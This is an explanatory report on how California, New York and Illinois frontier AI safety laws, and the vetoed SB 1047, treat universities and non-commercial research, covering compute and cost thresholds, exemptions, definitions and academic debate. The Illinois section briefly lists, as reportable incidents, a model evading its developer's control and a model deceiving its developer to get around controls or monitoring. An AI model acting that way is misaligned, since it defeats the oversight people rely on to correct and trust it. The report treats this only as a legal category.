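# Academic and Non-Commercial Research in US State Frontier AI Laws

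## What frontier AI laws require and how they can leave research out

Frontier AI laws impose safety and transparency duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted one: California with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). These laws are clearly aimed at large companies, but universities, nonprofit institutes and public computing centers also do AI research. Only New York explicitly exempts certain academic research. In California and Illinois, whether the law covers a university depends on how much computing it uses, how much revenue it has, and how a few ordinary words in the statute are interpreted.

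All three laws target "catastrophic risk". Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls this definition virtually identical to those of California and New York.

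None of the three states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The laws mostly require them to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" for this reason. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

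### Training compute and the threshold

To train a neural network, software feeds it data in batches. For each batch, the software computes the network's output, measures the error, calculates how much each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights) contributed to that error, and adjusts each parameter slightly. Each addition or multiplication is one operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations.

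Engineers often estimate that total for a language model as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters, all used for every token, that trains on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. A chip that sustains 400 trillion useful operations per second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, would need close to 8,000 years. Ten thousand such chips would need nine or ten months.

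The three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute is a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure in advance, and it has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins. The number comes from federal policy. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is no longer in force. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm alert from July 2026, put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful" and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

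Illinois counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. California also counts fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the original run counts toward a laboratory's total when the laboratory downloads another developer's open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) and trains it a little further. If it does, a cheap experiment could produce a model that meets the legal definition of a frontier model.

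A frontier model must also be a foundation model, which Illinois defines as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A weather model trained only on atmospheric records would presumably not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

### Two classes of developer and their duties

A frontier developer is a person or organization that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A developer can therefore qualify on the first day of a training run, even if it never releases the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois wording does not limit this to revenue from AI, which matters for universities with large budgets.

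Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, with some exceptions. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) stresses that this duty applies to all frontier developers in California, too. The basic report is short. In Illinois, it must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put this information in its model card, the descriptive document that usually accompanies a release.

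Every frontier developer also has to report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

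The last of these could happen inside a laboratory that has never released anything, so incident reporting is the duty on smaller developers most likely to affect pure research. Illinois also prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliating against the safety staff who report it.

Large frontier developers have more duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. In Illinois the framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. From 2027 Illinois will also require them to register by filing a yearly statement of their identity, offices, main owners and contacts,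 and to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise has a section on disclosure by large frontier developers, while the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists no such filing among the duties. Only Illinois requires independent audits. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check each year whether it has complied, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions.

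| Duty | Who carries it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Incident report, usual deadline | All frontier developers | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Safety framework | Large only | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Registration | Large only | None | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
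| Independent audit | Large only | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |

Law firms disagree about whether New York's act protects whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states, but Davis Wright Tremaine finds none in New York. The act's section headings support Davis Wright Tremaine's reading.

Penalties also depend on the developer's size. In Illinois the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A small nonprofit that trained a frontier model there and failed to publish a transparency report would break the law but not face these fines.

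### Three ways to spare research

A legislature can explicitly exempt researchers from these duties. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1426. Exceptions*, the RAISE Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models. Such an exemption removes every duty regardless of the model's size, but someone must decide which institutions qualify and what counts as academic research.

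Thresholds can exclude research without mentioning it. A nonprofit that trains a model with 10^25 operations has no duties under the three laws, because the threshold is 10^26. This is simple to administer, and no one has to inquire into the developer's motives. But researchers are protected only while they stay below the threshold, and computing is getting cheaper. California's law provides for recommendations to the legislature on updating its scope, but Orrick warns that there is no guarantee the thresholds will keep pace, and that a developer outside the law today may not stay there. Under the revenue test, even a nonprofit that crossed 10^26 would avoid the framework, registration and audit duties if its revenue stayed at or below $500 million.

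Finally, a law can exclude organizations or activities through its definitions, regardless of compute or revenue. In Illinois, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the law defines "person" through a list of private entities that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so government bodies appear not to qualify. The Illinois law also does not count giving outsiders access to a model as "deploying" it if the access is mainly for them to study, develop or evaluate the model.

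Under the second exclusion, a laboratory that shares a frontier model with another research group for research does not have to publish a transparency report. It must still report critical safety incidents, because that duty begins with training and does not depend on deployment. An exclusion from the definition of "person" removes both duties.

### Four kinds of non-commercial developer

Non-commercial developers are universities, nonprofits and public bodies that train models but don't sell the models or access to them. The laws classify these developers in ways that have little to do with their research.

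Private universities, such as Columbia or Stanford, are nongovernmental organizations and so count as persons under Illinois law. They avoid a law's duties only if an exemption applies or they stay under a threshold. Public universities, such as the University of Illinois, are state institutions, so a definition that covers only nongovernmental bodies may exclude them. Computer science departments at a public and a private university could therefore run the same experiment but have different duties.

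Independent nonprofits are research organizations that belong to no university, such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which trains and releases open-weight language models. Their work can be indistinguishable from a university laboratory's, but an exemption for accredited colleges does not cover them.

State-funded computing consortia, a newer kind of body, give researchers access to computing power that a single university would struggle to afford. New York has Empire AI, which the RAISE Act exempts by name. SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for research. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), an earlier bill, proposed a counterpart called ILCompute, but the act that became law does not create one. A consortium may supply the machines without training models itself. When a professor trains a model on them, the frontier developer is presumably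 the professor's university, and an exemption for the consortium would not settle whether the university is exempt.

Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based. On that reading, a Massachusetts university that released a frontier model to the public could have duties under all three.

### Timeline

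The three laws share a template that California developed after a failed first attempt. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes that attempt, SB 1047, as a stricter version of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report SB 53 was meant to implement. New York passed a differently designed bill that same month and later rewrote it to follow California's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* attributes the rewrite to a deal between the governor and the legislature.

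- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with amendments already agreed.
- Spring 2026: New York enacts those amendments.
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 in Illinois.
- January 1, 2027: the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

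Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that, as of November 29, 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers, but its sponsors are rewriting it to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

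## California's SB 1047: a cost threshold in place of a university exemption

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. It was much stricter than the three laws that followed. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down, to write and follow a safety protocol, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. The bill had no revenue test, so a nonprofit that trained a covered model would have had the same duties as Google.

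The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) begins with findings that credit the state's "remarkable public and private universities" with part of its lead in AI. The findings also give the state a role in keeping AI innovation and computing power "accessible to academic researchers and startups, in addition to large companies". However, findings only explain a law's purpose, and the operative sections contain no exemption for universities. Those sections mention academics mainly as advisers, who would have held at least two of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models and whose views a state agency would have had to consider when it updated the thresholds. The bill also planned CalCompute, which SB 53 later took up.

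The June 5 version of the bill mentioned "noncommercial research purposes" in a section on prices. That section required operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, but let them give academic institutions and noncommercial researchers free or discounted access. This exception relaxed a rule for the operators, not for researchers who used the clusters to train models. The legislature later dropped the pricing rules, including this exception.

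### From a compute test to a cost test

In March 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It set no cost threshold. The performance test was the greater concern for university labs. Because training methods improve, matching a given level of performance takes less compute each year, so a lab could have come under the bill with a training run far below 10^26 operations.

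The AI Alliance objected to this wording on behalf of open-source developers. IBM and Meta launched the group with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, among which it lists UC Berkeley and Cornell. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the group argued that the bill seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level".

These early versions offered developers one exemption, which lawmakers first called a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption". Before training, a developer could compare its planned model with an existing one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had an exemption. If the new model would be no more capable, the developer could certify this to a state agency under penalty of perjury and avoid the requirements for a shutdown capability and a safety protocol, along with most of the other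 duties. A developer that made an honest mistake had until 30 days after training to report it, and had to stop running the model until the developer complied.

This was probably the closest the bill came to an exemption a university could have used, although it depended on the model and not on who trained it. A lab rebuilding a known, harmless model to study it would have had a fair case, but a lab trying to build something more capable would not.

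Opponents called the exemption unworkable. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose comments appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), argued that developers had to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train it until they knew. This overstates the problem, because a developer without an exemption could still train the model after putting the safeguards in place. The AI Alliance made the stronger objection that a model counted as hazardous even if the hazard appeared only after outside experts had modified it, a possibility hardly any developer could rule out.

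The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June. It reasoned that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the threshold are inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense. The same reasoning would count against an exemption for models trained by universities.

By then Wiener had changed the threshold itself. On May 20, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the bill could burden academic researchers. He wrote that he was exploring changes to make clear that academics would face no new requirements if they were not spending enough to train a frontier model from scratch. The June 5 version did this by adding a cost test. It dropped the performance test and covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would cost more than $100 million.

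Developers would have had to calculate that cost at average market prices for cloud computing, so a university could not have stayed under $100 million by using donated chips or a subsidized public cluster. Falling market prices would have helped it, though. At the H100 speed used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million and the bill would have covered the model, but at $1.40 an hour it costs about $97 million and the same model would have been outside the bill.

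Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says the change was meant to keep smaller developers exempt as cheaper computing allowed them to pass 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee pointed out that if models costing less than $100 million turned out to be dangerous, regulators would have had to wait for a new law, because only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold. A state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027.

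Universities are more likely to fine-tune large models than to train them, since a lab that cannot afford to train one can download one and train it further. Brookings notes that under the May 16 version, a developer could alter someone else's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. The June 5 version set a limit at 25% of the original model's training compute. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the final bill added a second threshold, a fine-tuning cost of more than $10 million. A lab that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it met both thresholds.

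The Assembly committee compared a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A university lab could therefore have changed a model's behavior substantially while staying far below the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

| Version (2024) | New models covered | Fine-tuned models treated as new | Exemption for less capable models |
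|---|---|---|---|
| March to May | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | None | Yes |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 25% of the original compute | Yes |
| Late June | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | No |
| Final, August | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No |

Brookings describes the final bill as exempting academics. In practice it probably did, but only because no academic lab was likely to spend $100 million on computing for one model.

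### How the final bill treated research use

Before training a covered model for any purpose, a university would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. It would also have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and send that copy to the attorney general. Even if it never released the model, the university would have had to undergo annual audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

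Other duties applied later, before a developer released a covered model for commercial or public use, or used it for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards and make harms traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited the use or release.

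This protected research on the model but not research that used it as a tool. Computer scientists at the university could have measured how the model's abilities grew during training, or tested it for dangerous ones, without triggering the later duties. But if the chemistry department wanted to use it to search for new catalysts, the university would first have had to complete the risk assessment and put the safeguards in place. The June 5 version had been more lenient, because its later duties began only with "commercial, public, or widespread use". The cost floor made the bill less likely to apply to a university, but later amendments tightened the rules on research use for any university it did cover.

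Releasing a model for free would not have exempted its developer from the bill's requirements, because the bill treated public and commercial use alike. Suppose a nonprofit institute spent $150 million in donations on computing for a training run above 10^26 operations, then posted the weights online for free download. Within 30 days of the release, the institute would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. If it broke the law in a way that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the market cost of the computing, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

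### Which universities counted as developers

The final bill defined a developer as a person that performs the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tunes one beyond the thresholds. Students who downloaded a model to study it and labs that modified one lightly were therefore not developers. A university that operated a computing cluster might also have had duties, such as checking customers' identities, but only if the cluster had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which would take tens of thousands of H100 chips.

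The definition of "person" included the phrase "any other nongovernmental organization", as did the later Illinois law, so it plainly covered private universities but perhaps not public ones. The University of California is a doubtful case because the definition also listed corporations, and the Regents, the body that legally runs the university, is a corporation. The bill might therefore have covered Stanford but not Berkeley, though nothing in the findings, where legislators praised public and private universities together, suggests that they intended this.

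### Academics for and against

In August 2024, faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024), itself a leading opponent, lists the campuses but not the number of signatories. The signatories argued that the bill would harm research by discouraging companies from releasing open models, and that its carve-outs for open-weight models were insufficient. They also considered AI risk forecasting and the assessment of models' capabilities "unscientific", which, if true, would undermine the testing at the center of the bill. Brookings reports a related objection from Caltech researchers, who thought it virtually impossible to guarantee a model's safety. At that time the bill required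 "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from full certainty, and the final version required only "reasonable care".

Other academics urged Newsom to sign. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) had 81 signatories, from the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to doctoral students, and about a third were at UC Berkeley. The signatories disagreed about which risks were most serious, but all thought voluntary commitments were not enough, because commercial pressure rewards companies that cut corners. They noted that leading developers had already promised to do much of the testing the bill required, and saw no reason for it to remain optional. Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had also written in support on August 7, calling the bill "an important and reasonable first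 step" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024).

A letter requesting a veto drew more signatures, mostly from industry. *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) listed 228 signatories, a few of them twice. The first three were Berkeley professors, and the others included Yann LeCun of New York University, who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist. William Wang, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, added that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research on UC campuses. He named no provision that would do so, and one is hard to find, since no UC campus was training $100 million models.

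In its statement, the AI Alliance quoted the findings' passage about access for academic researchers and argued that the bill's requirements would directly contradict it by reducing access to the most advanced models. The Alliance asked for a workable limited duty exemption, duties confined to models under the developer's control, and exceptions for open-source releases, but not for a university exemption.

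Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, was one of the few opponents who argued that universities would soon train covered models. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill...*, conceded that academic models were below the threshold but expected them to cross it if governments rebalanced AI investment toward the public sector. She described the threshold as a certain amount of compute *or* a cost of $100 million. The bill had by then required both for two months, so her scenario would have required a public investment of more than $100 million in computing for a single model.

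### Whether researchers would have lost open-weight models

Most of the academic opposition concerned models that universities use but do not train. Researchers need a model's weights to retrain it or study how it works internally, but companies that offer only a chatbot or a paid interface usually keep the weights private. Academics therefore depend on companies that spend heavily on training and then publish the weights. If a law makes publishing riskier, companies may stop, and researchers would lose access even though the law places no duty on them. Joseph Gonzalez, one of the Berkeley professors who asked for a veto, wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which he considered essential to AI research, including safety research. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* makes the same point about interpretability, the study of models' internal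 workings. Mozilla (2024) argued more broadly that open models make it easier for academic institutions to use AI.

An exemption for universities would not have met this objection, because the duties in question were the companies'.

The sponsors replied that they had already protected open releases. Gandhi wrote *Setting the Record Straight* for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models the original developer controlled, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model took over responsibility for it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener cited the same two features in response to the open-source community.

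As the sponsors said, the final bill would have let a company publish a model without keeping the power to switch off other people's copies. Li had warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone could delete. Wiener had written in May that the shutdown duty ended once a developer released the weights, but the bill's wording was less clear. Brookings found that when Li's article appeared, the bill limited the duty to what the developer controlled only for copies and derivatives, not for the covered model itself. The final amendments extended that limit to the model.

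The $10 million rule is a weaker answer because it relieved the original developer of responsibility only for very expensive modifications, while the modifications most likely to make a model dangerous are cheap. According to Brookings, people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The Assembly committee had doubted whether a developer could guarantee that a model would remain safe after fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the original compute. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that companies that release open code essentially cannot track how others change it. A company planning to publish weights would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with them.

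The standard for that judgment was reasonable care, which is less than a guarantee. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, a reply to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stressed that developers did not have to predict every use of a model, only to take reasonable precautions against a few extreme harms. The bill also did not count harms from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Brookings argued that existing negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, in which case the bill would have changed their incentives less than its critics feared.

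Academics who supported the bill also accepted that it might keep some models closed. Russell and colleagues wrote that developers would have a reason not to publish weights "where the risks are real and unreasonable". They saw this as an advantage because nobody can recall a model after release, and they compared it to other sciences, where researchers sometimes decide that a line of work is too dangerous to pursue. They disagreed with the bill's academic opponents about how often a powerful open model would pose an unreasonable risk, and whether companies that were unsure would keep their models closed.

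Nobody could have settled this in 2024. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no openly available model had reached 10^26 operations, so researchers would have kept every model they were then using. Any loss would have come later, from models that companies might otherwise have released. In a letter of August 19, House Science Committee Democrats argued that a California law could not stop developers in other states from publishing modified models that Californians could then download. If so, researchers would have lost less than the bill's opponents claimed. Gandhi maintained that the law would reach every company doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would have closed much of the gap for large companies and made the loss to researchers more likely.

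The sponsors therefore rebutted the objection to the kill switch but not the wider objection. The bill would still have given companies some reason to withhold their most capable models from everyone, including academics. The strength of that reason would have depended on how courts interpreted reasonable care.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, in a passage the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted. He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law that singled out models by cost and compute could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not accounting for whether people used a system in high-risk settings.

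None of these reasons concerned academic research in particular. In his veto message, Newsom credited research and education institutions with helping California lead in AI and warned generally against curtailing innovation, but he did not address universities' dependence on open-weight models. If anything, his criticism of the threshold suggested that regulation should cover more models. The bill had left universities out because they train smaller models, which fell below its high cost threshold.

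The California State Senate names three leaders of the expert group that Newsom then convened: Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Li.

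## New York's RAISE Act as passed in 2025: an exemption for academic research, and universities' opposition

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in New York on March 5, 2025, five months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a Senate version on March 27, and both houses passed the bill on June 12. Like SB 1047, it combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold and had no revenue test, but it added an exemption for universities.

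The exemption was one sentence in the definition of "large developer". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the June text. A large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing, or a distilled version of such a model that cost more than $5 million. (To distill a model, a developer uses it or its outputs to train a smaller model with similar abilities.)

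The act imposed duties only on large developers, so it required nothing of a university that was not one. Before deploying a frontier model, large developers had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, put safeguards in place, and keep records of their tests. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. They also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

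### What the exemption covered

The bill did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". The words "to the extent" limited the exemption to a university's academic research. If Columbia had trained a frontier model to study how such models learn, that work would have been exempt. If its admissions office had then used the model to sort applications, that use would not have been academic research, and Columbia could have owed the full set of duties, because the bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deploying it. The same might have been true if Columbia had offered the model to undergraduates as a tutor, since teaching is not research.

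This wording fits poorly with the definition of a large developer, which depends on what a person has done in the past, while the exemption refers to what a university is doing now. If the exemption depended on why a model was trained, a university that trained one for research could later have used it for anything and stayed exempt. If it depended on the university's current activity, the bill would have applied as soon as the university used the model for something else. The text did not settle the question, but its present tense favors the second reading. That reading would also have stopped universities from training a model as research and then selling access to it without any safety duties.

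The word "accredited" limited the exemption to institutions whose teaching an outside agency has reviewed and approved. Independent research organizations do not normally seek accreditation, so the Allen Institute for AI would not have qualified. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review lists "universities and research institutions" as excluded from the bill, but the text mentions only colleges and universities. The clause did not require the university to be in New York, so Stanford could have used it.

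The bill defined 14 terms, including "trade secret" and "model weight", but not "academic research". A court would probably have considered whether the researchers meant to publish, whether faculty directed the work and whether anyone was paying for the results. These factors can conflict, as when a company pays for a project that professors run and intend to publish, but asks to use the model six months before others can. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, so in practice that office would have decided first which projects it considered academic.

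Public universities may not have needed the exemption, because the bill's definition of "person", like SB 1047's, ended with a reference to nongovernmental organizations. Read literally, the bill would have let the State University of New York train a frontier model for any purpose without becoming a large developer, while Cornell would have been exempt only for its academic research.

The bill also left unclear how its cost threshold applied to donated or subsidized computing. It valued computing at market cloud prices, as SB 1047 had, but defined compute cost as the cost "incurred to pay for" computing, so a university that paid nothing could have argued that it had incurred no cost. The threshold counted only the final training run, not failed runs or small experiments.

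### Drafting history

The Senate bill that Gounardes introduced, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), already contained the exemption, in the same sentence and the same place. It also repeated the exemption in a section on developers about to train their first frontier model. That section required anyone whose planned training run would make them a large developer to publish a safety protocol before starting, unless they were an accredited university doing academic research.

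Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a legislative tracking page, lists amended versions of the Senate bill on June 3 and June 9. Its page for the Assembly bill, *A 6453* (2025), lists amended versions on May 16 and June 9. In the end, the sponsors removed several of the stricter provisions but left the academic exemption unchanged.

| Provision | Senate bill, March 27 | As passed, June 12 |
|---|---|---|
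| Exemption for academic research | Yes | Yes, same wording |
| Safety protocol before a first frontier training run | Yes, except for academic research | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Distilled models that count as frontier models | All | Those costing over $5 million |
| Ban on contracts that shift liability to users | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of total compute cost | $10 million |
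| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of total compute cost | $30 million |

Some of these changes would have affected a university that fell outside the exemption. Removing the duty to publish a protocol in advance left a developer with no obligations during its first frontier training run, because it was not yet a person that "has trained" a frontier model. The new penalties, however, were relatively harder on small developers. The maximum penalty for a first violation rose from $7.5 million to $10 million for a university that had spent $150 million on computing, but fell from $50 million to $10 million for a company that had spent $1 billion.

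According to the transcript in New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the Senate Rules Committee sent the bill to the floor with more than 80 others on June 12. Both houses passed it that day. Bores gave an indirect clue to the reason for the exemption in an interview for *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said he considered the bill aligned with the state's other AI efforts, including the Empire AI consortium. It would have been odd for New York to fund computing for university researchers and then regulate them like a company such as OpenAI.

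The analysis in the National Law Review suggests another motive, listing the exemption among several features that seemed designed to address criticism of SB 1047. If so, the exemption addressed only a small part of that criticism, since most of the academics who opposed SB 1047 feared losing access to companies' open-weight models.

### Who is responsible when a university passes on a model

The sentence after the exemption covered transfers of ownership. If a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties from then on. This applied even if the recipient had never trained a model or spent $100 million. Without this rule, a company could have bought a finished frontier model and deployed it with no duties, while the seller remained responsible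 for a model it no longer controlled.

The rule matters for universities because they often pass their inventions on to companies. Suppose a private university in New York trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for research. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier, the computing is worth about $150 million, so the model exceeds both thresholds. The university is exempt while it trains and studies the model. Whether it stays exempt depends on what it then does with the model.

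A university that publishes a model's weights deploys the model, because anyone can then use it. If publication is part of academic research, the university stays exempt and nobody has any duties under the bill. The people who download the model are not large developers, because they did not train it and an open license lets them use it without giving them full ownership. There is a good case for counting publication as research, since other researchers need the weights to check and extend the work. The bill did not distinguish between releasing weights to researchers and releasing them to everyone, but a release that also lets any company build products on the model goes beyond what checking a result requires. If the attorney general persuaded a court of that, the university would have needed a published protocol and adequate safeguards before the release.

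If the university licenses the model to a company, it still owns the model, so the transfer rule does not apply, even if the company is the only licensee. Licensing for money does not look like academic research, so the university probably has the duties of a large developer. The company has none of these duties unless its own models already make it a large developer. The university would be responsible for safeguards on a product that someone else runs. It could make the company promise to maintain the safeguards and to cover any penalties. The March version of the bill might have voided the promise to cover penalties, but the June version had no such rule. The university has a better claim to the exemption if the license is for a joint study and not for a product.

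If a college sells all its rights in a model to a spin-out founded by its own researchers, the spin-out becomes the large developer and has no exemption, because it is not a college. *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that supports such laws, also says that colleges are exempt for academic research but "commercial spin-outs are not".

The transfer rule would apply only if the university gave up all its rights, though, and universities usually keep the right to use their inventions for research and teaching. If this university did so, the spin-out could sell the model without being a large developer, and the university would be in the same position as if it had granted a license. Owning shares in the spin-out would presumably make no difference, because they are not rights in the model. It is also unclear who would have to prepare the safety protocol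 for the sale itself, since handing over the weights makes the model available to a third party, but the spin-out's duties start only "after such transfer".

A spin-out from a public university might have escaped the Act altogether, because the transfer rule applied when "a person" transferred the rights. If a state university is not a person, the rule would not have reached the company that bought its model. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended this. The rule would also have been hard to apply if a company had donated a frontier model to a university for research. It would have made the university the large developer, while the sentence before it provided that the university was not one.

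### The AI Alliance campaign

The AI Alliance, the open-source group that had opposed SB 1047, also opposed the RAISE Act. In June 2025 it wrote to New York lawmakers of its "deep concern" and called the bill unworkable. On November 23, while the bill was waiting to go to Governor Hochul, the group began running ads against it. A month later, Hayden Field reported on the campaign in The Verge article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025). Using figures from Meta's Ad Library, Field estimated that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 and might have reached more than two million people.

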